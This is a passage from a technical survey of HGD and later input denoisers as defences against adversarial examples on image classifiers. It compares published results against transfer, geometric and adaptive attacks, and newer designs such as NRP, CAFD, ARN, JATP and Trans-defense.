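Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, measured how much of a perturbation a denoiser has to remove. They attacked ResNet-152 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, deleted a random share of each perturbation and classified the resulting images. Because they knew the exact perturbation, they could delete part of it without damaging the photograph, which no real denoiser can do.

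Deleting 80% of an FGSM perturbation at ε = 8 raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images. Deleting half of the perturbation had almost no effect on accuracy at ε = 4 or ε = 8. At ε = 1, deleting 80% still left accuracy nearly 30 points below its clean level.

The linear account of adversarial examples predicts roughly this result, because a fifth of an ε = 8 perturbation shifts a linear score as far as a full perturbation at ε = 1.6. Without a defence, ResNet-152 was 16.4% accurate under full FGSM perturbations at ε = 1 and 11% at ε = 2.

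Niu and colleagues also generated perturbations with projected gradient descent at ε = 8 and used a wavelet transform to split each one into a coarse band and three fine bands, for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Accuracy was 2% when they removed the coarse band, 0% when they removed any one of the fine bands, and 70% when they removed everything except the diagonal band. A filter that removes only fine detail therefore leaves enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier.

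Niu and colleagues did not test HGD, and random deletion is a poor model of how it works. Random deletion always leaves part of the attack in place, whereas LGD, a form of HGD, tends to subtract more than the attacker added. Their results still help to explain why smooth perturbations are dangerous. If a trained denoiser misses the coarse part of an attack, that part alone can mislead the classifier.

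### Transfer attacks in 2025 and 2026

Developers of transfer attacks still use HGD as a target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many such attacks under the same conditions. They computed perturbations on ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet-style images at ε = 16, mostly in ten steps. They cite the original paper for HGD and mention no retraining in their settings, which suggests they used a released model.

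The table gives failure rates for HGD, for an adversarially trained classifier and for DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with an image generator called a diffusion model. The last column is for an undefended vision transformer (ViT), a classifier that divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. Variance tuning corrects each gradient using gradients from random points nearby, and the gradient relevance attack also uses nearby gradients.

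| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | HGD | Adversarial training | DiffPure | Undefended ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 5.9% | 39.7% | 8.7% | 7.5% |
| FGSM | 8.8% | 40.0% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| Momentum | 17.9% | 40.6% | 13.3% | 14.5% |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 47.5% | 41.9% | 22.9% | 31.9% |
| Gradient relevance attack | 73.6% | 49.7% | 41.3% | 46.3% |

HGD had the lowest failure rate of the four against FGSM and iterated FGSM, the attacks that Liao and colleagues trained it on, but the highest against variance tuning and the gradient relevance attack. The adversarially trained classifier's failure rate rose by only ten points from the weakest attack to the strongest. The measure counts every wrong label, so much of this classifier's 40% is probably mistakes it also makes on clean images.

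HGD is a better choice than adversarial training if attackers use FGSM. Assuming they will is risky, because Wang and colleagues have published code for the stronger attacks, and an attacker needs only an ordinary ResNet-50 to run them.

The attack in *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) relies even less on fine-grained noise. It uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to compress a photograph into a short code, then adjusts the code instead of the pixels so that the decoded picture misleads an ordinary classifier. The decoder tends to turn small changes in the code into smooth, coherent changes in the picture. At each step, the attack also averages the loss over four random combinations of resizing and cropping, a broader version of averaging over shifts.

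Shaar and colleagues tested five defences, including HGD. Against the group of defences that clean the input, they report improvements of up to 34.3 percentage points over earlier attacks, though the largest gain may not be for HGD. Their limit of ε = 16 is also softer than usual, because the attack penalises larger changes but does not clip the picture afterwards. Some pixels may therefore change by more than 16, which could give the attack an advantage over those that enforce the limit strictly.

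### Geometric changes

All the attacks so far in this section change pixel values within a fixed or approximate budget. A geometric attack instead moves parts of the picture by tiny distances. The result can look natural, but it is harder to correct with a denoiser that estimates a perturbation and subtracts it.

Suppose an edge separates a dark area with pixel values of 50 from a bright area with values of 200. If the attacker moves the edge by one pixel, the pixels along it change by 150. Liao and colleagues trained HGD on perturbations no larger than 16, so its training never required corrections of this size. DUNET could in principle output a correction of 150, because subtraction can turn any image into any other, but it would have to locate the edge's original position and change only the pixels beside it. A network that moves the image back could undo a uniform shift with two numbers,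 the horizontal and vertical offsets.

In *Learning Defense Transformers for Counterattacking Adversarial Examples*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2021) built a "defence transformer", which is unrelated to vision transformers. A U-net first processes the image, and a second network then chooses how to rotate, scale and shift the whole image. Li and colleagues trained both networks to make a fixed classifier output the true label.

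The team trained a new HGD for comparison. On CIFAR-10, they trained both defences only on additive attacks because they considered geometric attacks unsuitable for HGD. The table shows accuracy with a ResNet-56 classifier under oblivious attacks. The last two rows are geometric attacks: stAdv, which moves individual pixels slightly, and ADef, which deforms the image in repeated steps.

| Attack | No defence | HGD | Defence transformer |
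|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| FGSM | 21.0% | 90.2% | 92.3% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | 0.0% | 90.5% | 90.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3.7% | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| stAdv | 0.4% | 44.7% | 85.6% |
| ADef | 4.3% | 82.6% | 86.9% |

HGD handled the additive attacks about as well as the competing defence and kept more accuracy on clean images. It was weak against stAdv, trailing the other defence by 41 points. It did much better against ADef, another geometric attack, so geometric changes do not always defeat it.

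The defence transformer's lead on FGSM images may not be real. It was more accurate on them than on clean images, and on CIFAR-100 it scored 75.5% on FGSM images, while the bare classifier scored 71.1% on clean ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the defence corrected some images that the classifier had mislabelled even when clean, but label leaking is another possible explanation.

Another of their experiments tested the network that rotates and shifts the image without the U-net. It reached 73.8% against stAdv, well above HGD, but only 57.2% against FGSM, well below HGD. This supports the view that moving the picture helps against geometric attacks and changing pixel values helps against additive ones, although this network and HGD also had different training losses.

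On ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained both defences on FGSM images alone and tested them with three classifiers.

| Classifier | HGD, clean | HGD, projected gradient descent | HGD, stAdv | Defence transformer, stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.6% | 73.9% | 59.5% | 61.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 74.6% | 74.3% | 60.3% | 60.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 74.8% | 74.5% | 59.8% | 61.2% |

HGD lost almost nothing to 100 steps of projected gradient descent, although it had trained only on a one-step attack. It lost 14 to 15 points to stAdv. The defence transformer, which can move the image, did less than two points better, which suggests that HGD's reliance on subtraction was not the main obstacle. The lack of geometric examples in HGD's training set may explain much of the loss, but the ImageNet test included no HGD trained on such examples to check this.

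On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues also tried three attacks that were new to both HGD and the defence transformer. Against functional attacks, which can recolour an image by applying one function to all its pixels, HGD's accuracy was 9.0% and the transformer's was 63.5%. Against an attack that changes a single pixel, they scored 53.6% and 64.8%. Against perturbations designed to survive random transformations, they scored 20.7% and 50.7%; HGD's result fits the success of shift averaging against the contest's HGD. On CIFAR-100, projected gradient descent computed through the defences themselves reduced the accuracy of both to below 0.1%.

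### Very small perturbations

In *AdvFilter*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2021) claim that HGD performs badly on very small perturbations because it overemphasises high-level features, but their own experiment contradicts this. They trained an HGD-style denoiser and tested it on 1,000 images with ResNet-50, attacking the classifier alone with 40 steps of projected gradient descent.

The table compares HGD's accuracy with that of AdvFilter, the defence the paper proposes. AdvFilter replaces each pixel with a weighted mixture of the pixels around it, using weights that a network predicts separately for each pixel. It makes two cleaned versions of the image, suited to different strengths of attack, and blends them. The ε values are on the usual 0–255 scale.

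| ε | No defence | HGD-style denoiser | AdvFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 91.3% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| 0.08 | 73.3% | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| 0.26 | 26.8% | 53.2% | 76.8% |
| 0.77 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| 1.3 | 0.6% | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| 2.6 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.4% |

The HGD-style denoiser nearly doubled accuracy against tiny perturbations (ε = 0.26) and lost less than one point on clean images, though AdvFilter did better. Accuracy with the denoiser collapsed at the larger perturbations HGD was meant for. The HGD that Uesato and colleagues tested in 2018 kept 75% accuracy under an oblivious attack at ε = 2, so the collapse is probably due to a fault in the retrained copy.

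The training set is a likely cause. Huang and colleagues used 5,000 photographs, each attacked at 12 strengths from ε = 0.03 to ε = 128. Only four of these strengths fall within the range of 1 to 16 that Liao and colleagues used. The choice of strengths greatly affected another denoiser in the same paper, a filtering denoiser. Its accuracy at ε = 2.6 was 52.5% when it was trained only on strong attacks, compared with 0.4% when it was trained on all 12 strengths, but its accuracy on clean images fell to 79.1%.

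Results on CIFAR-10 also vary widely between retrained versions. The HGD-style denoiser that Huang and colleagues tested raised a ResNet-50's accuracy only from 34.5% to 34.9% at ε = 1.3, while a ResNet-56 with the HGD that Li and colleagues trained reached about 90% under several attacks. A poor result from a retrained HGD is therefore weak evidence against the method, and other teams may not be able to repeat a good one.

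Huang and colleagues also put a denoiser, which adds a correction to the image, in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Up to ε = 13, a range that covers the budgets most studies use, this changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. At ε = 77, where the noise is easy to see, it raised accuracy from 14.8% to 29.0%.

### Using one denoiser with another classifier

When Liao and colleagues tested a ResNet with an LGD trained with another classifier, they included no attack computed on the ResNet alone. Li and colleagues tested this kind of attack on CIFAR-10, using an HGD trained with ResNet-56 against attacks computed on a VGG-16 classifier. Accuracy under FGSM was 65.1%, compared with 90.2% for attacks computed on ResNet-56. Under ADef, it fell from 82.6% to 38.6%. The denoiser still gave some protection to a classifier it had not been trained with, but much less than Liao's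 results had suggested.

HGD performed worse on chest X-rays. Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, trained it to protect classifiers that sort X-rays into COVID-19, pneumonia and no disease. They used a VGG-19 both to guide the training and to compute FGSM and projected gradient descent perturbations, with ε between 0.8 and 8. They then tested the denoiser with the same VGG-19 and with CovidNet, a classifier with a different design.

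| Training loss | Attacked X-rays, VGG-19 | Attacked X-rays, CovidNet |
|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 8% | 64% |
| Pixels | 8% | 64% |
| Logits | 82% | 33% |
| Pixels and logits | 76% | 38% |

The VGG-19 column shows Liao's main finding in a new field. Training the denoiser with the pixel loss did not improve accuracy, while the logit loss brought it to within nine points of the 91% on clean X-rays. With CovidNet, the same denoiser reduced accuracy more than the attack did. The attack lowered it from 87% to 64%, and denoising lowered it further to 33%.

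Kansal and colleagues report each class's F1 score, which combines how many of the class's cases the classifier finds with how often that label is right. With the logit loss, CovidNet scored 0.50 for no disease and zero for both illnesses. If the test set had equal numbers of each class, a classifier that labelled every X-ray healthy would get the same scores and an accuracy of 33%. The denoiser had apparently hidden every sign of illness that CovidNet relied on.

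Kansal and colleagues use "white box" and "black box" to describe whether the protected classifier also guided the denoiser, rather than how much the attacker knew. The attacks on VGG-19 were oblivious and those on CovidNet were transfer attacks, so no attacker knew about the denoiser.

The number of classes may affect how well a denoiser works with a new classifier. Matching an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 logits restricts the denoised image much more than matching three. With fewer restrictions, the denoiser can make more changes that work for the classifier used to train it but cause errors in another. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and its loss of protection also falls between the other two. But the studies also differ in their attacks and training data, so this is only a possible explanation.

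Kim and Joo (2022), in *Time-Constrained Adversarial Defense in IoT Edge Devices through Kernel Tensor Decomposition*, examined how HGD's running time limits its use on small computers such as those in vehicles. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a board for running neural networks outside data centres, DUNET took about twice as long as Inception v3, and the two together took about 247 milliseconds per image.

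Kim and Joo retrained HGD with the logit loss and compressed the four layers that required the most computation, using Tucker decomposition to replace each large convolution with three smaller ones. This reduced the number of multiplications in one layer from 1.70 billion to 0.42 billion and cut the whole denoiser's computation by about 25%. Better GPU scheduling also saved time, and the two changes together cut the average time for denoising and classification by 51.7%.

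At ε = 4, compression reduced Inception v3's accuracy by at most 1.78 points under oblivious attacks and by 0.41 points under transfer attacks from Inception v4. With the same denoiser and ResNet-152, it reduced accuracy by less than half a point. The attacks were again FGSM and a four-step version of it, so the study shows that HGD can run faster and still defend against the kinds of attack it was first tested on. The study did not test newer transfer attacks or an adaptive attack.

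### Vision transformers

No published study appears to have tested HGD in front of a vision transformer. A developer could train an HGD denoiser for one, because a vision transformer can supply the logits and gradients that HGD needs. But the tests that paired HGD with classifiers it was not trained with all used convolutional networks, so they are little evidence of whether an existing denoiser would work with a transformer.

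The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes vision transformers (ViTs) as undefended targets. The gradient relevance attack fooled the undefended ViT 46.3% of the time and HGD 73.6% of the time. The lower rate does not show that the ViT is secure, because the attacker computed the perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and perturbations transfer less well between such different designs. Shaar and colleagues fooled a similar undefended ViT on 71.3% of images with perturbations from ResNet-50 and on 93.7% with perturbations from VGG-16.

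*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) attacks HGD and other defences with perturbations computed on transformers. It reports that the attack is about 2% stronger than in its earlier test against defences of this kind, but that figure covers HGD and several other defences together.

### Results by attack and classifier

Unless otherwise noted, the table gives accuracy on attacked images with HGD in place. The contest entry's figures are 100% minus its failure rates.

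| Attack | Classifier protected by HGD | What the attacker knew | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from other networks, ε = 16 | Contest entry with four classifiers | Neither network's weights | 95–98% |
| Diverse inputs with shift averaging, from four networks, ε = 16 | Contest entry with four classifiers | Neither network's weights | 17.4% |
| Additive attacks | CIFAR-10 ResNet-56, HGD retrained | Classifier only | 88–91% |
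| stAdv (geometric) | CIFAR-10 ResNet-56, HGD retrained | Classifier only | 44.7% |
| stAdv (geometric) | ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161, HGD retrained | Classifier only | 59–60% |
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 0.26 | ResNet-50, HGD-style denoiser | Classifier only | 53.2%, up from 26.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 2.6 | ResNet-50, HGD-style denoiser | Classifier only | 0.2% |
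| FGSM and projected gradient descent on X-rays | VGG-19 that guided the denoiser | Classifier only | 82%, up from 8% |
| The same attacked X-rays | CovidNet | Neither network's weights | 33%, down from 64% |
| FGSM and four-step FGSM, ε = 4 | Inception v3, HGD retrained and compressed | Classifier only, or neither network's weights | Within 1.8 points of the uncompressed HGD |
| Projected gradient descent through the denoiser, ε = 4 and 8 | CIFAR-100 ResNet-56, HGD retrained | Both networks | Below 0.1% |
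| Any attack | Vision transformer | Not applicable | No published test found |

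## Denoisers built to repair HGD's weaknesses (2019–2025)

HGD failed against attackers who knew about the denoiser, and it handled smooth or geometric changes badly because its training set contained nothing like them. To address these weaknesses, one team later moved the denoising into the classifier and trained the whole network against attacks. Others kept a separate denoiser in front of the classifier but changed its design or the attacks used to train it.

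### Denoising inside the classifier

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, by Cihang Xie and colleagues, builds on the same observation as HGD, that a perturbation that is hard to see in the pixels causes a lot of noise in the classifier's features. In one example at ε = 16, a ResNet-50 responded mainly to the informative parts of a clean photograph of a digital clock. With the adversarial version, it also responded to irrelevant regions and labelled the clock a space heater. HGD tries to prevent this noise by changing the image, whereas Xie's team filters the features partway through the network.

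They added four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152, one at the end of each main stage. The best version uses non-local means, a filter that replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

Here x_j is the list of feature values at position j. The weight f(x_i, x_j) depends on how well the features at the two positions match, and C(x) rescales the result. If many positions show the same patch of sky, averaging them keeps what they share and weakens noise that varies between them. The block then passes y through a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position, and adds the result to the original features to preserve detail that the filter would remove.

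Xie's team trained the whole network on adversarial images only. For every batch, they ran 30 steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 16 against the network's current weights. The attack therefore passed through the denoising blocks and changed as they changed, whereas HGD was trained on a fixed set of images computed without the denoiser. Xie's method takes far more computation. Even without the blocks, training a ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

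They tested the network by running projected gradient descent through all of it, including the blocks, to make it classify each image as a randomly chosen wrong class. Comparing two ResNet-152s with the same adversarial training, one with the blocks and one without, shows how much the blocks contribute.

| ResNet-152 with adversarial training | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
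| Without denoising blocks | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| With four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

Most of the robustness comes from adversarial training, and the blocks add three to four points of accuracy under attack. They also add three points on clean images, so a 2,000-step attack lowers accuracy by about as much with the blocks (22.7 points) as without them (23.1). The blocks seem to make an adversarially trained network more accurate in general rather than protect it from perturbations in particular. In ordinary training, they changed clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Xie's team gives no results for these ordinarily trained networks under attack, so there is no evidence that the blocks protect a classifier without adversarial training.

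The extra parameters do not explain the gain, because Xie's team found that blocks with every type of filter they tested did better under white-box attack than blocks that kept the 1 × 1 convolution but had no filter. But filtering without the 1 × 1 convolution lowered accuracy after 100 steps to 36.8%, below that of the network with no blocks.

The gain holds against an attacker who knows the denoiser, and increasing the attack from 1,000 to 2,000 steps made it only slightly stronger. Still, 42.6% is probably not the worst case at ε = 16, because an attacker who accepts any wrong label has an easier task than one who aims for a random class. The method also lacks the main convenience of a denoiser, because the developer has to retrain the classifier. Adversarial training reduced the ResNet-152's clean accuracy from 79% to between 62% and 65%.

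Xie and colleagues also tested HGD's winning contest entry against the five best attacks from 2017. They counted an image as correct only if the defence labelled all five adversarial versions correctly. At ε = 32, twice the largest perturbation in HGD's training set, HGD scored 0.04%. It was weakest against the attacks by Akiba's team and toshi-k, and scored 13.4% without them. Xie's own network was also trained with ε = 16, but it scored 43.1% without denoising blocks, 46.4% with four, and 49.5% with one after every residual unit of the ResNet.

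A related network won the 2018 contest, which used the same strict rule. The network was 50.6% accurate against 48 unknown attacks, compared with 40.8% for the runner-up and 8.6% for the third-placed entry.

### Training on disturbed features instead of wrong labels

HGD learned from attacks that raise a classifier's loss for a particular label. In 2020, Naseer, Khan and colleagues, in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a denoiser that trains on a broader kind of perturbation. They called it the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP). Its training attack ignores labels and changes a network's features as much as the budget allows:

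$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; d\big(F(x'),\, F(x)\big)$$

F(x) is the set of features from a middle layer of a fixed VGG network, and d is the distance between two sets of features. The attack first adds random noise to the image, because otherwise there would be no feature difference to increase, and then takes repeated sign steps, as in iterated FGSM. Naseer's team expected these perturbations to be useful for training because they transfer well to other networks. Transfer was best from the third convolution of VGG-16's third block. Lower layers respond to simple patterns, and higher layers are too closely tied to the class labels.

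The purifier's loss has three parts:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{features}} + \gamma L_{\text{pixels}} + \alpha L_{\text{critic}}$$

The first part compares the VGG features of the purified and clean images, much as HGD does, but in a middle layer. The second compares their pixels. For the third, a critic network learns to distinguish purified images from clean ones, and the purifier learns to fool it, which helps restore natural texture. HGD used neither of the last two losses. The feature loss matters most. Without it, training did not produce a useful purifier, while removing the pixel loss reduced accuracy only slightly.

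Naseer and colleagues also designed NRP without the direct path from input to output in HGD's DUNET, because that path could carry the perturbation into the purified image.

They trained NRP without labels on 25,000 photographs of everyday scenes, then placed it in front of an Inception ResNet v2 that had undergone ensemble adversarial training. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at ε = 16, with perturbations computed on four ordinary classifiers together. The HGD figures match those Dong's team had published for the contest entry.

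| Transfer attack | HGD contest entry | NRP |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| FGSM with shift averaging | 29.9% | 7.9% |
| Diverse inputs | 57.7% | 11.4% |
| Diverse inputs with shift averaging | 82.6% | 31.9% |

NRP did far better against the smooth perturbations that shift averaging produces. The systems used different classifiers, so the denoisers may not account for the whole difference. The paper's abstract also slightly overstates the progress. It compares NRP's 31.9% with HGD's 82.6%, which it calls the previous state of the art, although an older denoiser, APE-GAN, had a rate of 74.5% in the same test.

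NRP is trained without class labels, so one purifier can serve different tasks. Naseer's team tested NRP in front of Mask R-CNN, a network that finds objects in photographs, against perturbations from a trained generator. At ε = 16, the attack reduced the detector's average precision from 59.9 to 8.1, and NRP raised it to 50.3. On clean photographs, NRP lowered precision from 59.9 to 54.4.

The team also considered an attacker who knows NRP's training data and method but lacks its weights. They trained two substitute purifiers with different designs, attacked each one together with a ResNet-152, and transferred the perturbations to the protected Inception ResNet v2. The attacks succeeded 16.1% and 18.8% of the time. A similar attack from ResNet-152 that ignored the purifier had succeeded 17.8% of the time, so knowing the method seems to have barely helped the attacker. But the attacker in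 this test had neither the purifier nor the classifier it protected, and NRP failed in 2021 when another team gave the attacker both networks.

### Features weighted by the predicted class

*Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) directly addresses error amplification. Its class activation feature based denoiser (CAFD) has the same DUNET architecture as HGD. Dawei Zhou was the first author of this paper and two others from 2021 on repairing denoisers.

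A class activation feature shows how much one channel of the last convolutional layer supports the predicted class. If f^k is the output of channel k and w^k is the weight that connects it to that class, the feature is

$$\varphi^k = w^k f^k$$

A strong response in a channel with zero weight therefore contributes nothing. The training attack changes these features as much as possible within ε = 8, and the denoiser learns to restore them. As with NRP, a critic encourages natural texture.

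Zhou's team tried two losses. One compares the weighted features directly, and the other, which gave better results in most tests, compares the features and the class weights separately. The class weights depend only on which class the network predicts, so small changes to the image usually leave them unchanged and give the denoiser no gradient to learn from. This makes the second version close to FGD, the HGD variant guided by the top convolutional features. CAFD's advantage over HGD may therefore come mostly from its training attack.

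The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19 classifier, calculated from the paper's error rates. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that need no tuning. The faster Wasserstein attack limits how far brightness moves across the image instead of how much each pixel changes.

| Attack | HGD | CAFD | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 91.1% | 89.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 53.1% | 87.2% | 68.2% |
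| AutoAttack | 54.3% | 88.2% | 69.4% |
| Diverse inputs with shift averaging | 64.5% | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| stAdv (geometric) | 80.0% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
| Faster Wasserstein attack | 53.1% | 64.4% | 60.3% |

CAFD's largest gains came against projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, where the comparison with HGD was also least even. Zhou's team trained HGD only on Carlini–Wagner perturbations but trained CAFD on perturbations with an L∞ limit of 8, the same limit as in those two tests. Against stAdv, CAFD led HGD by less than two points. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, CAFD did worse than adversarial training against the shift-averaging and Wasserstein attacks.

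CAFD worked well with classifiers it had not been trained with. Under projected gradient descent aimed at the classifiers, the denoiser trained with VGG-19 raised accuracy from 0% to 81.1% for a ResNet-50 and to 79.8% for a Wide-ResNet.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the denoiser, including one who trains a similar denoiser and attacks it instead of the original. All the results below are for projected gradient descent attacks on CIFAR-10. In the last two rows, HGD was trained on projected gradient descent examples instead of Carlini–Wagner examples.

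| What the attacker has besides the classifier | Accuracy with HGD | Accuracy with CAFD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.1% | 87.2% |
| A similar denoiser trained by the attacker | 35.0% | 43.2% |
| The denoiser, using approximate gradients | 15.0% | 48.8% |
| The denoiser, using exact gradients | 1.9% | 4.8% |

CAFD lost half its accuracy to an attacker who had only a similar denoiser, so keeping its weights secret would give limited protection. The 48.8% in the third row is a poor measure of security because the attacker approximated gradients unnecessarily. CAFD is differentiable, so an attacker can compute them exactly, and with exact gradients the defence failed almost completely. Zhou's team acknowledged that stronger protection against such attackers remained future work.

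NRP and CAFD fail for a similar reason. Their papers call the training adversarial because the attack increases a distance that the denoiser is trained to reduce. But the attack is still oblivious to the denoiser. It runs on a fixed network and never passes through the denoiser, so it cannot find the weaknesses that the denoiser develops.

### Features that different attacks leave intact

In *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried to make a denoiser less dependent on the particular attacks used in training by removing from its features any information about which attack had produced an image. In their adversarial noise removing network (ARN), an encoder turns the image into features and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. A third network, the attack discriminator, is trained to identify the attack from the features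 alone.

The encoder learns to defeat the discriminator. If there are K training attacks, it aims to make the discriminator give each one a probability of 1/K, which means that the features no longer reveal the attack. Its full loss is

$$L_E = L_{\text{pixels}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{norm}}$$

The pixel term stops the encoder from discarding the picture along with the traces of the attack. The last term pushes features from every attack towards the same standard Gaussian distribution, in the hope that features from an unfamiliar attack will also fall within the range the decoder can handle. The decoder uses the same pixel loss and a critic. Training uses no classifier, so ARN returns to the aim of total denoising.

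In one version, Zhou's team trained ARN and HGD only on targeted and untargeted projected gradient descent attacks. *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* reports the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet classifier.

| Attack | HGD | ARN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 91.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 60.6% | 61.3% |
| AutoAttack | 57.7% | 61.1% |
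| stAdv | 57.1% | 63.2% |
| Faster Wasserstein attack | 62.3% | 75.8% |

ARN was less than one point ahead of HGD on the attack that both had trained on and 13 points ahead on the Wasserstein attack, which fits ARN's purpose. On MNIST, when projected gradient descent could change each pixel by up to 40% of the brightness range, ARN was 84.7% accurate and HGD was 24.2% accurate.

The discriminator's contribution is less clear. Both training attacks are forms of projected gradient descent, so the discriminator can train the encoder to ignore only the difference between them. Much of the robustness to geometric attacks may come from the Gaussian term and the critic.

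Zhou and colleagues report that adaptive attacks succeed less often against ARN than against earlier defences. A defence can achieve this and still be weak, because adaptive attacks had already reduced HGD's accuracy to zero in 2018. CAFD also did better than HGD under such an attack but still misclassified 95% of the images.

### Training against attacks on the whole system

In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that placing denoisers in front of already robust classifiers made the classifiers much easier to fool when an attack targeted both networks together. They called this the robustness degradation effect.

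The team identified two causes. The first is that the training attacks are computed without the denoiser. When the team retrained HGD and APE-G, a later version of APE-GAN, on attacks computed through the denoiser and classifier together, both became more robust. The second cause, which kept this from solving the problem completely, is that an attacker can use the denoiser to enlarge a perturbation. In one test, the adversarial images differed from the clean ones by an average of 7.5 in L1 distance, and the denoised images differed by 18.7. A classifier trained to tolerate changes of up to ε can therefore receive an image that has changed by much more.

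Their remedy, Joint Adversarial Training based Pre-processing (JATP), computes new attacks through the current denoiser at every training step:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; d\big(f_l(D(\tilde{x})),\, f_l(D(x))\big)$$

As before, D is the denoiser and f_l gives the classifier's features at layer l. The attack looks for the input whose features, after denoising, differ most from those of the denoised clean image. The denoiser then minimises

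$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,(1-p_y(x))\,L_{\text{features}} + \beta\,\|D(x^{*})-x\|_2$$

while the classifier's weights stay fixed. L_class penalises a low probability for the correct class and a high one for the strongest wrong class. L_features measures the change in features that the attack has just increased. It counts for more when p_y(x), the probability that the system gives to the correct class for the clean image, is low. The last part compares the denoised image with the clean photograph.

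JATP therefore needs class labels for the denoiser's loss, although its attack does not use them. It also needs far more computation than HGD, because the developer cannot prepare the adversarial images in advance.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The attacker had full access to both networks. The team trained the denoisers with another robust ResNet-18 and then moved them to this one.

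| Denoiser | Clean | Projected gradient descent | Faster Wasserstein attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 43.3% | 24.4% |
| APE-G | 82.5% | 27.4% | 14.2% |
| HGD | 82.6% | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| NRP | 82.4% | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| JATP | 83.7% | 41.7% | 22.1% |

HGD and NRP had almost no effect on clean accuracy, so a developer who tested only clean images would not have noticed a problem. The result for NRP contradicts the reassuring result from Naseer's team, although Zhou's version of NRP was smaller than the original.

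JATP removes most of the damage, but the classifier is still slightly more robust without it. The classifier used in training was also more robust alone, with 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 43.3% with JATP. The team also trained the denoiser jointly with a classifier, then used that denoiser with other robust classifiers. This raised accuracy under projected gradient descent by at most 0.6 points, from 43.3% to 43.9%, which is too small a gain to justify the extra network.

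Even these figures may slightly overstate robustness. In the same experiment, HGD scored 17.4% under AutoAttack and 13.8% under projected gradient descent. AutoAttack should be at least as strong as projected gradient descent, so it was probably not working at full strength against the systems with denoisers.

All four classifiers in the study had already been adversarially trained, so the results do not show whether JATP could make an ordinary classifier robust, which is what HGD's developers set out to do. The denoiser was attractive because it avoided the need for adversarial training of the classifier, and it loses that advantage if a developer has to train a robust classifier first.

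JATP helps explain what lets a denoiser work with different classifiers. When Zhou and colleagues removed the pixel loss, the denoiser mainly became less effective with other classifiers. This fits the chest X-ray experiment by Kansal's team, in which a denoiser trained only on one classifier's logits made another classifier perform worse. Matching the pixels gives the denoiser a target that all classifiers share, and the robustness comes from the attacks computed through the whole system.

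### Wavelets and a retrained classifier

Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, returned to a pixel loss with a much newer network. They observed that attacks damage an image's fine detail more than its coarse structure. Classifiers also use the fine detail, so deleting it would reduce accuracy on clean images. They therefore designed a denoiser that processes coarse and fine information separately and then combines them.

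Transformer layers extract features from the image and from the sum of the three detail bands of its wavelet transform. Cross-attention then combines the two sets of features, using the image features to select which detail-band features to draw on. The network repeats this at two smaller scales and rebuilds the image from all three scales. To limit computation, its attention layers compare channels instead of every pair of positions.

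The denoiser minimises the Charbonnier loss, a smooth version of the absolute pixel error:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2 + c^2}$$

where c is a small constant. Like any pixel loss, it gives no direct protection against error amplification. Pramanick's team deals with leftover errors in a second stage. They freeze the denoiser and retrain the classifier on denoised adversarial images, so that it learns to recognise pictures with the denoiser's typical flaws. Guo's team had done something similar in 2017 with smoothed photographs.

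The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ResNet-34 that scored 92.1% on clean images before the defence was added. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 5% of the brightness range, or about ε = 13.

| Attack | Denoiser only | Denoiser and retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.7% | 84.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 74.8% | 83.3% |
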